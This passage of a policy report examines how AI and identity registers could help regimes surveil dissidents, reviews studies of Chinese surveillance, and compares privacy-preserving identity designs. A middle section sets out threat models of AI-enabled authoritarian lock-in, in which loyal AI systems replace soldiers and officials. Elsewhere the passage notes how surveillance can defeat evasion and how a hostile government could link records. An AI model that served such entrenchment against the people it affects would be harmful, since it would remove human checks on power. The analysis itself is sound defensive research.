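| Two | 100 | 9.8 | 9% |
| Three | 1 | 9.7 | 91% |

So the argument depends on whether the errors are independent. Forethought makes the same point about having several AI systems check one another, which easily removes errors only if they are uncorrelated. Suppose that one innocent person in 1,000 looks like an organiser in every kind of record, perhaps because she is a union lawyer or a dissident's sister. In a population of one million, every check would flag the same 1,000 people, so even ten checks would leave the police with about 110 innocent people for each real threat.

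Three models that use the same phone logs would probably make many of the same mistakes. A model that uses phone logs, another that uses messages and an officer who talks to the neighbours would have fewer mistakes in common. Linked records therefore help with prediction too, because they give the police several kinds of evidence about one person. But they can also spread an error, since if somebody else's messages are in Marta's file, every check that uses the file will attribute that person's opinions to her.

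The police can also search only the people linked to a known activist. Her call records let them list her contacts and her contacts' contacts, about 2,500 people in the earlier example. Suppose five of the ten threats are among them. The same 99% accurate system would flag those five and about 25 innocent people, so one flagged person in six would be a threat. It would miss the other five threats, who have no connection to anyone the police know about. The improvement comes from retained call records and registered SIMs, with no change to the system.

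Anastasopoulos and Lian treat human review mainly as a bottleneck, because it removes the speed that made AI attractive. For 10,000 people the bottleneck is small. If each review took two hours, 11 officers could finish them all in a year, and at roughly $100 for a full AI dossier, a second look at everyone would cost $1 million. The authorities in Xinjiang had more than 15,000 officials for every million Muslims. A poorly organised government might still waste the results. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, cite a study of a tax department whose software correctly identified fraudulent firms, which inspectors confirmed did not exist. The department had no clear process for acting on the flags and responded slowly and inconsistently.

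A stronger argument is that people adapt to surveillance. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. When people learn that the police look for certain words or journeys, they use coded language or leave their phones at home. Officials manipulate the data too. Those under pressure to make their county look stable may hide incidents, while those under pressure to look vigilant may exaggerate them.

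Better AI would overcome some attempts to evade tracking. A language model can often work out the meaning of new slang that a list of banned words would miss, and a phone left at home is itself a clue, as it was in Xinjiang. People who never write about politics and never carry a phone also find it hard to recruit strangers, so a regime could benefit from their caution even if its model never identified them.

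A more basic difficulty is that nobody could establish that such a system was 99% accurate. If the police detain Marta because a model flagged her, they never learn whether she would have organised anything. A model trained on past detentions would learn to pick the kind of people officers used to detain, and every new detention would appear to confirm its predictions. More computing power would not reveal what detained people would have done. Governments would learn more by watching flagged people without intervening, but few police chiefs would want to explain why they had let a real organiser carry on.

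### Protests that surveillance did not prevent

During the pandemic, China gave residents a health code, usually green, yellow or red, that could determine whether they were allowed to travel, enter public places or leave home. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that some people got a red code and had to quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. In 2022, after a corruption scandal at rural banks in Henan province, local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to protest.

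Anastasopoulos and Lian present the Henan case as a failure that destroyed trust in the system. It also shows how easily officials can act against people they have already identified. They needed only a list of depositors and a way to change each person's code, and did not have to predict anything. Changing the codes did not end the dispute, and a demonstration by depositors that July ended in violence.

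In October 2022, banners on Beijing's Sitong Bridge attacked the surveillance state and called for action against a "dictator". In November, people in several cities protested against lockdowns by holding up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to ban. On 7 December the government announced its broadest easing of restrictions since the pandemic began. It also detained or pressured some protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian call such cycles of tightening and sudden loosening "threshold whiplash".

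The government may have come out of the protests stronger than it appeared. It gave up a policy that was already under economic strain, but it stayed in power and later punished some participants. A system that identifies people cannot stop a crowd that has already gathered, but it can let the police visit participants one at a time in the following weeks.

Iran is evidence against the view that tracking decides whether a regime survives. After the protests that began in 2022, the government installed AI cameras to detect women without headscarves, but many women kept defying the rule. The cameras did not prevent an uprising in January 2026, when millions of people demonstrated across all 31 provinces in the largest protests since 1979. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. Its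 survival depended on enough armed men obeying orders to shoot.

None of these cases tests a model that predicts who will become a dissident. The health codes were meant to sort people by their risk of infection, and Iran's cameras were used to detect uncovered hair. The choice of cases also favours the view that surveillance fails, because protests that surveillance prevented cannot be observed. Estimating how many it prevented requires comparing places with more surveillance to places with less.

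### What researchers have measured

Xu compared about 2,860 Chinese counties as the Golden Shield Project spread. The project's first phase consisted mainly of population databases, ID scanners and internet monitoring, without face recognition, so Xu's study comes closer than any other here to testing what identity infrastructure does without capable AI. About 40 prefectures, the level of government above counties, finished this phase by 2005, and the other 280 finished later.

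Counties in the early prefectures increased their spending on police, prosecutors and courts by 3.6% to 11.6% more than other counties, depending on the method. These figures exclude the system itself, which the central government mostly paid for. The estimate covers only two years after the system was in place. The prefectures that finished first may also have differed in other ways, though Xu found that spending in the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand.

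The second phase added street cameras. The 660 pilot counties and districts each detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than other places. The average was 0.13, so Xu describes the increase as almost a doubling, but it amounts to only about 66 more people a year across all the pilot areas. The data come from a US congressional commission's list of known cases, so the true number is higher, but the figure still suggests that the government picks out individuals instead of arresting crowds.

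Xu argues that a ruler who cannot tell committed opponents from mildly discontented people has to buy off everybody, with welfare or other benefits. Once he can identify the committed opponents, he can jail them and spend less on the rest. Welfare and farm spending did grow more slowly in the early prefectures. This shortfall was about 60% larger than the extra spending on security, so the police budget alone does not explain it. If Xu is right, surveillance also hurts people the police never notice, because the government has less reason to keep them happy.

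By 2017, the pilot areas no longer had more political prisoners than other places. The police may already have detained most active dissidents, or people may have learned to hide. Xu's data cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the second would support the argument that people adapt.

*To Repress or to Co-opt* measures repression, not whether repression works. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tried to measure the effect of police face recognition on unrest in China. Police buy more face recognition after unrest, so a simple comparison would make the technology look like the cause. When people are protesting somewhere in China, local weather helps determine whether unrest also breaks out in a particular prefecture. The researchers used this relationship to predict unrest in each prefecture, then checked whether the same conditions produced less unrest where police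 had already bought more face recognition.

In a prefecture whose police had bought one standard deviation more face recognition, the effect of the weather was about a quarter smaller. Where police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, it was at least half smaller. AI bought by public banks, hospitals and schools did not weaken the weather's effect, so the result probably does not just reflect well-run local governments that buy a lot of technology.

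Cameras without face recognition had no effect either, perhaps because the police could not identify the people they filmed. A contract signed in August 2018 with a city police department in Heilongjiang province required a face recognition system covering at least 30 million people. The police probably could not have obtained reference photos of that many people without the state's identity records.

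The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, with a margin of error from almost no effect to about half. The data cover 9,267 events reported in the news between 2014 and 2020, including demands and threats as well as protests, but not the blank-paper demonstrations, which came later. Technology that prevents some local incidents might do much less against people who are angry about the same thing in many cities at once. Beraja and colleagues also say that their results do not mean China's stability rests mainly on AI.

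The political scientist Minxin Pei argues in his book *The Sentinel State* that the Chinese Communist Party keeps control mainly through people and organisation, and less through face recognition and satellite tracking (Cheung 2024). He estimates that China's domestic security agency has about 100,000 agents ("The Sentinel State", The Diplomat, 2024). East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had 91,000 full-time officers, and China would need 8.4 million to match that ratio to population.

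China's surveillance relies heavily on informants. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), Pei estimates that they make up roughly 0.7% to 1.1% of the population, or about 10 to 15 million people, most of them unpaid. The authorities also keep two watch lists that together cover about 8 to 12 million people, according to Asia Experts Forum's *Professor Minxin Pei on his book “The Sentinel State”*.

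Informants can warn the police about a protest before it happens, which prediction software does badly. A classmate who hears Marta planning a demonstration can report it even if the plan appears in no database. The police can then put her on a list and use linked records to follow her. Deng, Demes and Chen, in *Xi Jinping’s Surveillance State*, likewise describe a merger of digital technology with grassroots organisations.

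Xu expects digital surveillance to reduce the need for human agents, and there is some evidence for this. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer officers in the year after buying face recognition, and more of the new recruits went into desk jobs. But police recruits don't include informants, whose number could stay the same even as police hiring falls. Pei's figures show how many people China uses for surveillance, but they don't measure how much control it would lose without them. Models that can read private messages might replace some of those people, but not informants who report what they hear in person, such as classmates.

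Pei told the podcast Democracy Paradox that surveillance will remain a major obstacle to democratic forces in China but "will not be the decisive factor". China's government survived throughout the period these studies cover, so none of them can show whether it would have collapsed without surveillance.

### From surveillance to lock-in

Forethought asks what has brought governments down in the past and whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove those causes. It defines AGI as AI that can do any relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Forethought barely mentions identity, so the last column here is this report's assessment of how much each change would depend on registers.

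| What ended earlier regimes | What AGI might change | How much this depends on identity registers |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion or pressure from abroad | One state or alliance could gain overwhelming military and economic power | Hardly at all |
| The ageing and death of leaders | AI systems could pursue a leader's goals indefinitely | Not at all |
| Soldiers, police or officials who turn against the leader | AI systems could replace them | Slightly, until the replacement is complete |
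| Popular revolt | Loyal machines could defeat it, and surveillance could find its organisers early | Substantially for finding organisers, little for using force |
| New technologies and ideas that change people's values | A dominant government could outlast them or suppress them | Slightly |

Ageing may do less to end dictators' rule than it seems. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which Forethought also cites, found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be right, since many dictators lose power long before they would die of old age, while the most durable regimes eventually have to find a successor.

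Replacing human enforcers with machines would probably matter most to a regime's survival. A ruler today needs thousands of people to carry out his orders, and any of them might refuse, as Iran's forces could have done in January 2026. With machines, a ruler could stay in power even if nearly everyone hated him. This would not always require identity records, since an armed drone can clear a square without knowing who is in it.

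Using AI tracking to stay in power depends on AI systems that reliably do what the ruler wants, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. Forethought argues that a dominant government would find it easier than AI companies do to make its systems reliable, because it could use systems of roughly human ability, test them slowly and ban more capable ones. A government still competing with rivals would not have these options.

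A ruler has to worry about his own officers until machines replace them. Linked records would help him watch them, but he does not need a register of the whole population for that, because their names are already on the payroll. Xu suggests that a government that catches opponents early has less need to send in the army, so its generals have less power over it and are less likely to stage a coup. If so, a register built to watch civilians would also indirectly give the ruler some protection against his own army.

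Tracking matters most for preventing revolt. Forethought considers an extreme case in which a separate loyal AI system watches each person all the time. It estimated in 2022 that renting hardware roughly comparable to a human brain cost $10 an hour, so watching 40 million people around the clock would cost about $3.5 trillion a year. If the price of computing fell by a factor of 6 to 300 over a decade, the range Forethought takes from past trends, the annual cost would be between $12 billion and $580 billion.

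A system that tracked Marta continuously would not need an ID number to link her face, phone and bank card. But to assign a watcher to every person, the government would first have to find everyone, including people who don't want to be found. The resulting list would be a register, even if the government never issued ID cards.

Forethought thinks a dominant government could stay in power with far less control over its population. It might need only to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, assembling a rival power or escaping into space. People could meet, complain and organise without endangering it. The government would then no longer need population control to survive, and identity registers would matter much less.

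Registers probably matter more in the years before a government reaches that position. According to Forethought, a regime could achieve lock-in gradually, first investing enough to expect a few decades of stability, then using those decades to make itself more secure. If face recognition and a population register helped a government survive one dangerous decade, it might have time to replace the soldiers and officials who could have refused its orders.

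Bullock and colleagues describe part of that transition, warning that surveillance and automating decisions now left to officials could push a free society towards a "despotic Leviathan", a state too strong for its citizens to restrain. An official who thinks an order is wrong can deliberately lose a file or warn someone. If software makes the decision and records already identify the person, the state doesn't need that official's cooperation.

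80,000 Hours estimates the chance of stable totalitarianism, a totalitarian regime that lasts for millennia or forever, at below 1%, though it calls the calculation highly simplified. Such a regime would have to arise, dominate much of the world and then entrench itself. Registers could help it entrench itself and perhaps survive until that stage, but they do little to help one country conquer others.

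## Identity systems designed to prevent linkage

A pension office and a bank both need to confirm who a person is, but they don't need to hold the same identification number for that person. If a state can confirm who people are without creating a shared identifier, it can keep most of the benefits of an identity system while making it much harder for a future regime to link people's records. Engineers have tried giving each office its own number for each person, letting people prove single facts about themselves from their phones, and leaving biometrics with their owners.

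### A different number for every office

Austria has used sector-specific numbers since 2004. Its residents' register gives each person one number, as Aadhaar does, but no office may use that number to identify people in electronic procedures. The technical description of ID Austria, the national login system, explains how an agency called the SourcePIN Register Authority turns it into many numbers:

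1. The authority encrypts Marta's resident number with a secret key. The result is her source number.
2. It joins the source number to a code for one branch of government, such as health or tax, and runs the two through a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do and practically impossible to reverse. The result is her number for that branch.

The sector number is Hash(Encrypt(key, resident number), sector code). The health and tax offices therefore hold different numbers for Marta, and neither can calculate the other's. Each private company counts as its own sector.

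The encryption matters because the algorithm is public. Austrian law, in the English version used in TU Graz's lecture slides (2019), requires the authority to publish the algorithm but not the keys. If the authority hashed the resident number directly, an attacker could try every possible number until one matched. At a billion attempts a second, trying all the 12-digit numbers would take about 17 minutes.

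When two offices have to cooperate on a case, the first office receives the second office's number for Marta in encrypted form, and only the second office can decrypt it, according to Digital Austria's *Sector-specific personal identifier (ssPIN)*.

The authority itself can undo these protections. Krenn, Lesaignoux and Ramacher (2026) point out in *bPk#* that it alone can link numbers across sectors, and that it can also find the person behind a number, for instance after a false statement or a death. With nine million residents and, say, 30 sectors, a complete conversion table would take 270 million hashes, which one processor core could compute in a few minutes. According to ID Austria, the Interior Ministry keeps the residents' register and also operates the source number register on the authority's behalf.

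The authority also takes part in every login that uses these numbers, so it learns who used which service and when. It answers more than 2.5 billion queries a year, over 270 per resident, though many come from offices updating their files. Krenn and colleagues warn that someone with only read access to this data could build detailed profiles of millions of people.

Austria's first design did not let any one agency see everyone's logins. Chip cards held each person's source number until phones replaced them, and software run by each service read the number from the card. Few people wanted to install a card reader, so the system moved to central servers, which were more convenient but let one agency see everyone's logins.

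Krenn and colleagues propose letting people's devices calculate the sector numbers again. The device would attach a proof that the number is genuine, which takes under 5 milliseconds to make and under 10 to check. The authority would then be involved only when somebody needed to link two numbers or identify a person. The design keeps these powers because the Austrian system requires them.

Sector numbers remove only one way to link records. Most offices also store full names and birth dates, which are usually enough for record linkage software to match their files. Marta's mobile number would link her records directly if she gave it to both offices. Separate numbers protect people best in files that contain none of these details, such as medical research data.

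### Showing part of a card

Many checks need no file on the person, such as a bar checking that Marta is over 18 or a museum checking that she lives in the city. She can prove either directly with a digital wallet, a phone app that holds signed statements called credentials. The issuer, usually a government office, signs each credential once and need not be told when she uses it. *Digital identity wallets* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, describes this as the main privacy advantage over a central login service.

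Selective disclosure lets Marta show one field and hide the rest. The usual method works like this:

1. The issuer adds a random value to each field (name, birth date, "over 18") and hashes each pair.
2. It signs the list of hashes and sends Marta's phone the list, the signature, the fields and the random values.
3. At the bar, her phone sends the signed list, the field "over 18" and the random value that goes with it.
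4. The bar's software hashes the field and the random value, finds the result in the list and checks the signature.

The bar cannot work out her name from that hash, because it cannot guess the random value that went into it. But the signature and the list are the same every time she uses the credential, so if the bar and a clinic compare records, they can see that one customer visited both. If the issuer kept a copy of what it signed, it can tell them her name. Slides from HPI, a German computing institute, describe the signature as a unique identifier for this reason.

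A partial remedy is to issue credentials in batches and use each copy once. Each copy has new random values and a new signature, so the bar and the clinic can't link Marta's visits by comparing them. If 40 million people each used five copies a week, the issuer would have to sign about 10 billion a year, or 330 a second, which is expensive but possible. The issuer still knows which copies it gave to Marta, and a list matching a year's signatures to their holders, at 50 bytes each, would fit on one disk.

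### Proving a signature without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The cryptographer Claus Schnorr devised a simple one that works even with tiny numbers.

Suppose Marta's secret is 7. Everyone knows that 2⁷ leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. (Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can work back from the remainder to the secret.) She picks a random number, 5, divides 2⁵ by 23 and sends the remainder, 9. The checker replies with a random challenge, 3, and she answers with 5 + 3 × 7 = 26. The checker then divides 2²⁶ and 9 × 13³ by 23 and confirms that both leave a remainder of 16.

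Someone who did not know the secret could prepare an answer to only one challenge in advance, and would fail if the checker picked any other. The checker learns nothing about the 7, because the random 5 hides it. Anyone could invent a convincing record of the exchange by choosing the 3 and the 26 first and then working out which opening number fits them.

In an anonymous credential, the hidden values include the state's signature and every field Marta does not disclose. For each proof, her phone disguises the signature with fresh random numbers, then proves that the hidden signature is valid and that the birth date it covers is early enough. Her proofs share no values, and the issuer has never seen them, so the bar, the clinic and the issuer could not link her visits through the credential even if they pooled all their records.

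They might still connect them in other ways, since a website also receives Marta's internet address and a bar may have a camera. If the service asks for her name, the proof doesn't hide who she is.

Cryptographers have worked on such credentials for about 25 years, but few people use them. According to EDPS, the secure chips in most phones can make only a few standard kinds of signature, and many anonymous credentials need others. Cancelling a lost credential is also awkward, because a service that checks a central list to see whether Marta's credential is still valid reveals to the keeper of the list where she is. If credentials expired quickly, her phone could prove that hers had not expired, and the service would not need to check the list.

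### The EU wallet

A 2024 amendment to the EU's identity law requires every member state to offer residents a free, optional digital identity wallet. The law is unusually strict about linkage. After an office issues a credential, neither it nor anyone else may obtain data that lets them track or link the user's transactions, unless the user authorises it. The wallet must also allow techniques that prevent linkage wherever a service does not need to identify the user.

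The technical rules fall short of this. EDPS reports that the two international standards the Commission chose for presenting credentials allow selective disclosure but not unlinkability, because the hashes and signatures act as identifiers. The Commission had not adopted anonymous credentials, reportedly because they were immature, lacked standards and were poorly suited to current phones. It was testing zero-knowledge proofs in a separate age-checking app. In a paper for a workshop that April, Moro (2026) still found that the wallet's specification defaults to formats that "fall short of true cryptographic unlinkability".

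Cryptographers criticised first the draft law and then its implementing rules, and EDPS credits them with improving both. *Follow-up to Cryptographers’ Feedback on the EUDI ARF* (2024) answered the objection about phones. It argued that earlier digital identity schemes had failed mainly because citizens would not buy special hardware, whereas many now own a phone with a secure chip. It also set out how to make anonymous credentials work with that hardware. More recent proposals wrap a zero-knowledge proof around the ordinary signatures that phones already support.

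The Commission and its critics also disagreed about whether to launch first and add anonymous credentials later or to wait for them. The drawback of launching first is that shops and banks will install software for the present format and will not want to replace it.

The launch is behind the legal deadline of 24 December 2026. Biometric Update's *Germany’s EUDI Wallet push highlights Europe’s implementation gap* (2026) cites a January assessment that 12 of the 27 countries were on track, and in September Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) counted three that had delivered. Liang's *Europe’s digital ID wallets move from pilots to public rollout* (2026) reports that Romania introduced its own wallet around then. On 2 December, Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) quoted a Latvian official, Gatis Ozols, who said that practically no country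 would meet the deadline. He may not have counted the wallets already in use because the Commission was still working on certification requirements.

Governments have also disagreed with the Commission over the details. At a meeting in May, Germany, France, Spain, Poland and others found "fundamental problems" in a draft of the rules, according to minutes seen by Euractiv.

Germany plans to release its wallet app, d-you, in January 2027. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Klappt das mit der digitalen Brieftasche?* (2026) reported that experts at a parliamentary hearing in October warned of over-identification, in which services demand a verified identity they do not need. In *Digitale Identitätengesetz (DIdG)*, a statement for the same hearing from the digital rights group epicenter.works, Lohninger and Zimmermann (2026) found that the German bill lacked essential safeguards. They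 concluded that the wallet might not earn enough trust for anyone to recommend it to the public. Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reported a broader warning from digital rights groups that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track.

Over-identification may matter more than the choice of signature. The legal protection of unlinkability does not apply when a bank or phone company must record who its customer is, and those records link names to payments and phones. The wallet could prevent new named records at bars, forums and websites that do not ask for identification today. Age checks are the most likely source of such records, since, according to Euractiv, the wallet would be central to any EU plan to keep children off social media.

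Making the wallet optional offers limited protection. *Lessons from National Digital ID Systems for Privacy, Security, and Trust* (Larkin and DiResta, 2025) compared seven national systems and found fairly high adoption whether or not the law required people to join, probably because they needed the ID for banking, benefits or a SIM card.

### Fingerprints that stay with their owner

A state can also check biometrics without keeping them. The enrolment office scans Marta's finger, writes the template to the chip in her identity card and deletes its own copy. When she later has to prove the card is hers, a reader scans her finger and the chip compares the scan with the template. The reader learns only whether they match. This kind of verification leaves no gallery for the police to search.

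*An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* (Mayrhofer, Roland and colleagues, 2025) describes the trade-off between central databases and identity cards. Whoever runs a central database can watch people use it, alter their records or shut them out. With a card, the owner controls access, but she can't use her services if she loses the card, and someone has to add each new entitlement to it.

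The larger drawback of deleting everyone's templates is that the office can no longer search for duplicates. A country with reliable birth registration may not need that search, but India did in 2010. Cryptographers have designed systems that report only whether a new applicant matches someone already enrolled, without revealing the stored templates, but these systems still depend on a gallery of everyone's biometrics.

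The office must also delete the photographs, because if it keeps them to print replacement cards, it has a face gallery even if it has deleted the fingerprints.

Mayrhofer and colleagues would eliminate the card too. In their prototype, a sensor recognises Marta and contacts a program that she controls, running on her phone, a home server or a rented server, which decides what information to send to the door or ticket gate. Their threat model includes issuers and services pooling their data to track her. But a transaction takes a few seconds, which is too slow for a busy station, and they have not yet verified the design's privacy properties. The system also needs a biometric sensor wherever people use it. A government could reprogram these sensors to keep what they record if it could also defeat the checks that detect altered software.

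### One human, one account

Some services need only to confirm that each account belongs to a different human. Larkin and DiResta describe personhood credentials, which would let users prove they are real or unique people without revealing personal information. Interest in these credentials has grown because AI can now produce convincing text, voices and faces in large quantities.

EDPS describes how such a system can create pseudonyms. Marta's phone combines a secret in her credential with the name of the website, much as Austria's authority combines a source number with a sector code. The phone then proves in zero knowledge that the secret comes from a valid credential. If she tries to open a second account on the same site, her phone produces the same pseudonym and the site can refuse her. Other sites receive different pseudonyms, and the issuer cannot link them because the secret never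 leaves her phone.

Personhood credentials hide what people do, but the issuer still has to make sure that nobody obtains two. It therefore needs a reliable list of the people who already have one, which is close to a register. In most of the countries Larkin and DiResta studied, the state controls both issuing and storage.

China's network identity service, whose rules took effect in July 2025, hides users' names from companies but not from the state. A user registers with her ID document and a face scan in an app backed by the Ministry of Public Security, and receives a network number and a digital certificate. When she uses these to log in to a platform, it receives confirmation that she is a verified person but not her name or ID number. This protects her a little, since a company cannot leak a name it never had. But the state's service confirms each login, so it can link every use of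 the certificate to her name.

Data flows much as it does in Austria's system, where a central authority also takes part in each login. The two systems differ mostly in what the law lets the authority do with its records and whether courts can enforce those limits.

### What a hostile successor inherits

Legal limits on linkage are the easiest to change, so the designs differ most in what would remain if a later government ignored every promise. That government could pass a new law, order a software update or take over the agency that holds the keys.

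| Design | New law | New software | New key holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector numbers | Offices must pool their files by name | Little need for it | Can join all files by lookup, including old ones |
| Ordinary signatures, issued in batches | Services must hand over the signatures they stored | App reports each use from then on | Can link past uses if the issuer kept its lists |
| Zero-knowledge credentials | Services must ask for names from then on | App reports each use from then on | Can issue false credentials, but cannot link past uses |
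| Biometrics on the card only | Everyone must enrol again | Offices keep new scans | Finds no gallery |
| China's network identity | No change needed | No change needed | The state already holds the keys |

Anyone who obtained Austria's key and the residents' register could link old records as well as new ones, because every office has stored sector numbers for years. Converting them all would take an afternoon. Officials who expected a hostile government to take power could destroy the key and the source numbers. Offices could keep using the numbers they already held, but nobody could calculate matching numbers for newborns, and the files would still contain names and birth dates that could be used to link them.

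Zero-knowledge credentials protect past uses much better, because no one's records ever linked one use to another. With some of these schemes, even someone with a future computer that could break the signatures could not find out who had made an old proof. Marta's phone is the weak point, because EU law requires the wallet to keep a log of her transactions so that she can check who asked for what, and police who make people unlock their phones, as Myanmar's do, could read it.

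A government could track a person's future uses of an identity app more easily than her past ones. It supplies or approves the app, so an update could make the app send the government a copy of its log. Independent programmers could notice this if the code is public and the published version is the one people install. Estonia lets residents see which officials have looked at their data, which gives a similar warning, but the state could turn that service off.

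If biometrics were kept only on cards, a new regime would have to collect them again. It could do so quietly by having enrolment offices keep a copy at each card renewal. If cards last ten years, it would have biometrics from about three people in ten after three years. Or it could call everyone in at once. At the three minutes per person that UIDAI measured in its trials, 1,000 stations working eight hours a day could scan 40 million people in 250 working days, if they all came. The delay would give people who feared the government some time and a clear warning, but Myanmar's military was collecting biometrics for its new ID cards within three years of its coup.

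## Registers or models: where prevention can work

When Myanmar's military wanted people's biometrics, it had to call them in, so everyone could see what it was doing. A police force that switches to a better language model doesn't have to tell anybody. People who would rather limit registers than AI models build on this difference. Their reasoning, the leverage argument, goes like this:

1. Tracking helps a regime control people only if it ends with a person whom officials can reach.
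2. Registers make most people reachable, and governments build them slowly, in public and by law.
3. Capable models spread fast, and nobody can recall a model once its developer has published its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
4. Limits on registers will therefore do more to prevent authoritarian lock-in than limits on models.

The conclusion also assumes that limits on registers would still have some effect after a government decided to break them.

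Tracking usually has to lead to a person the authorities can reach, but not always. A phone company can cut off all 20,000 SIMs at a protest without knowing who owns them, and an officer watching a live camera can have someone arrested on the spot without knowing their name. But a government that prefers to deal with protesters individually, after they have gone home, needs to know where they live. In Turkey, according to the cybersecurity site HEAL Security, the authorities used face recognition to identify and detain demonstrators the morning after rallies in March 2025.

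### Schemes that voters and courts stopped

Registers have mostly grown slowly. *Three Pillars of Identity Intelligence* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, dates civil registration in parts of Europe to the 1790s, after the French Revolution, and Britain's law on registering births and deaths to 1836. Even India needed more than five years to enrol its first billion people in Aadhaar. Opponents in several countries have used that time to stop a register.

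Britain went furthest in dismantling a register. A 2006 law created a National Identity Register, and the government began issuing identity cards to citizens in 2009. Both parties in the coalition that took office in 2010 had opposed the scheme, and Parliament abolished it that December. Within seven weeks, officials had destroyed about 500 hard disks and 100 backup tapes. The register held little data because only about 15,000 citizens had bought a card, roughly one resident in 4,000. Foreign residents still had to obtain biometric permits, and the passport office kept its photographs.

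In Jamaica, a 2017 law would have required everyone to enrol with biometrics and made refusal a crime. The Supreme Court struck down the whole law in April 2019, before enrolment began. Parliament passed a voluntary version in 2021.

Kenya's courts intervened later, when the government already had the data. In the spring of 2019, the government registered more than 36 million people, about three-quarters of the population, for a number called Huduma Namba. The High Court ruled in January 2020 that the scheme could continue only under a proper legal framework, and it barred the collection of DNA and location coordinates. In October 2021 it declared the rollout of the cards invalid because the government had not assessed the risks to people's data. The government kept the records. The next government launched a successor, Maisha Namba, in 2023. A court suspended it that December and lifted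 the suspension two months later.

All three governments later put forward another scheme, as Mexico's did after its Supreme Court struck down the second SIM register. In September 2025 Keir Starmer's government in Britain announced that it would put a digital ID on people's phones by August 2029. EFF reports that Starmer first said nobody could work in the country without it, and that a petition against compulsory digital ID reached almost three million signatures. In January 2026 the government backed down and said workers could use other documents.

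Opponents won time and better terms. Britain had 15 years before the next plan, while Kenya and Jamaica had two or three. The opponents succeeded because the governments obeyed courts and left office after losing elections, so these cases provide little evidence of what would happen under a government that did neither.

Kenya and India also weaken the premise that registers are slow to build and need a law. Kenya's mass registration took less than two months. India's government set up UIDAI by executive order and had enrolled close to a billion people by the time Parliament passed the Aadhaar Act in March 2016. Until then, opponents had no statute to challenge. When the Supreme Court ruled in 2018, nearly every adult was already in the register.

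### What the Taliban inherited

The Afghan government fell too quickly for anyone to have cleaned up its databases. The Taliban took their first provincial capital on 6 August 2021 and entered Kabul nine days later. By comparison, British officials had seven weeks to destroy a tiny register.

The United States and other donors had paid for much of what the Taliban found. American troops had collected fingerprints, faces and iris scans with handheld devices, much as Shrout recommended in 2011, and the Taliban captured some of the devices. The Afghan army and police had a payroll system with about half a million records, which foreign advisers had promoted as a way to stop commanders from drawing wages for soldiers who did not exist. Each record also held details of relatives and the names of elders who had vouched for the recruit. The Taliban could therefore use a soldier's file to find relatives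 and elders who had never enrolled themselves.

The Taliban already knew how to use biometric data. In 2016, its fighters stopped buses near Kunduz, reportedly used a fingerprint scanner to look for members of the security forces among the passengers, and killed about a dozen people.

Nobody has published a reliable count of the people the Taliban found through these databases after 2021. In many villages, neighbours would have known who had served in the army. The databases probably mattered more in cities, where a former soldier could otherwise have passed as a civilian.

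For the leverage argument, Afghanistan is evidence that a register should be limited long before the limits are needed. It also shows that a narrow file can be more dangerous than a national one, because a list of soldiers sorts people by loyalty to the old government and a population register does not. A campaign that stopped a national ID card but overlooked the police payroll would have missed the more harmful records.

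### Countries that already have a register

Most governments long ago finished the slow, public work of enrolling people in identity registers, and most also register SIMs. In those countries, officials only have to link the records, which they can do without calling anyone in. The national citizenship database that the US government unveiled in 2025 reused records that Americans had supplied for other reasons, so they did not have to enrol.

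Existing systems can also expand gradually, which gives opponents no single moment to oppose them. Kimery (2026), in *US House intelligence report urges CBP to use land border biometrics*, describes a congressional committee urging the border agency to collect more biometrics at land crossings so it can track travellers and "build profiles".

Governments bent on control are extending their own systems. Liang (2026) reports in *Myanmar's digital ID strategy comes amid a fraught landscape* that Myanmar is building a national digital identity system during a civil war, with smart cards, biometrics and a phone version planned under a roadmap to 2030. Russia is building profiles of people from the records of at least 14 agencies, according to HEAL Security. No campaign within these countries could repeal the registers, and foreigners have no say over them.

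Other records can also replace a register that a country has declined to build. Kimery (2026), in *ICE voter data, nonprofit investigations expose expansive surveillance machinery*, reports that the US immigration agency analysed voter data in bulk and planned to move it, with added information, into ELITE, an enforcement system from the software company Palantir. Voter rolls contain names and addresses because elections need them. In the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Why Anthropic is suing the Pentagon*, the conservative policy analyst John Peluso argues that an agency could use bulk data and AI to list gun owners without setting up a government gun registry, which many Americans think would violate their rights.

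A state with very capable AI could also build a proper register quickly. In the earlier linkage example, software missed about 9 million of 50 million people. Clerks spending two minutes on each case would need 300,000 hours, or about 150 person-years. If a model could check each case for ten cents, the job would cost $900,000, and many copies running at once could finish it in days.

AI can't supply a fingerprint or photograph that nobody ever took, so the state would still have to make people enrol. Mexico's experience suggests how quickly people comply when threatened with losing phone service. Customers linked about 39 million lines to their population numbers between late July and early December 2026, roughly 300,000 a day. At that rate, a country of 40 million would finish in a little over four months, though Mexico had a head start because nearly everyone already had a number.

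A country without a register therefore probably gains only a delay of between a few months and three years. That delay matters if something else could remove the ruler in the meantime. An elected leader who turns authoritarian has to survive the next election, and he would find it much harder to intimidate the opposition if he had to spend half his term enrolling people. The delay would help much less against a military government with no election to face.

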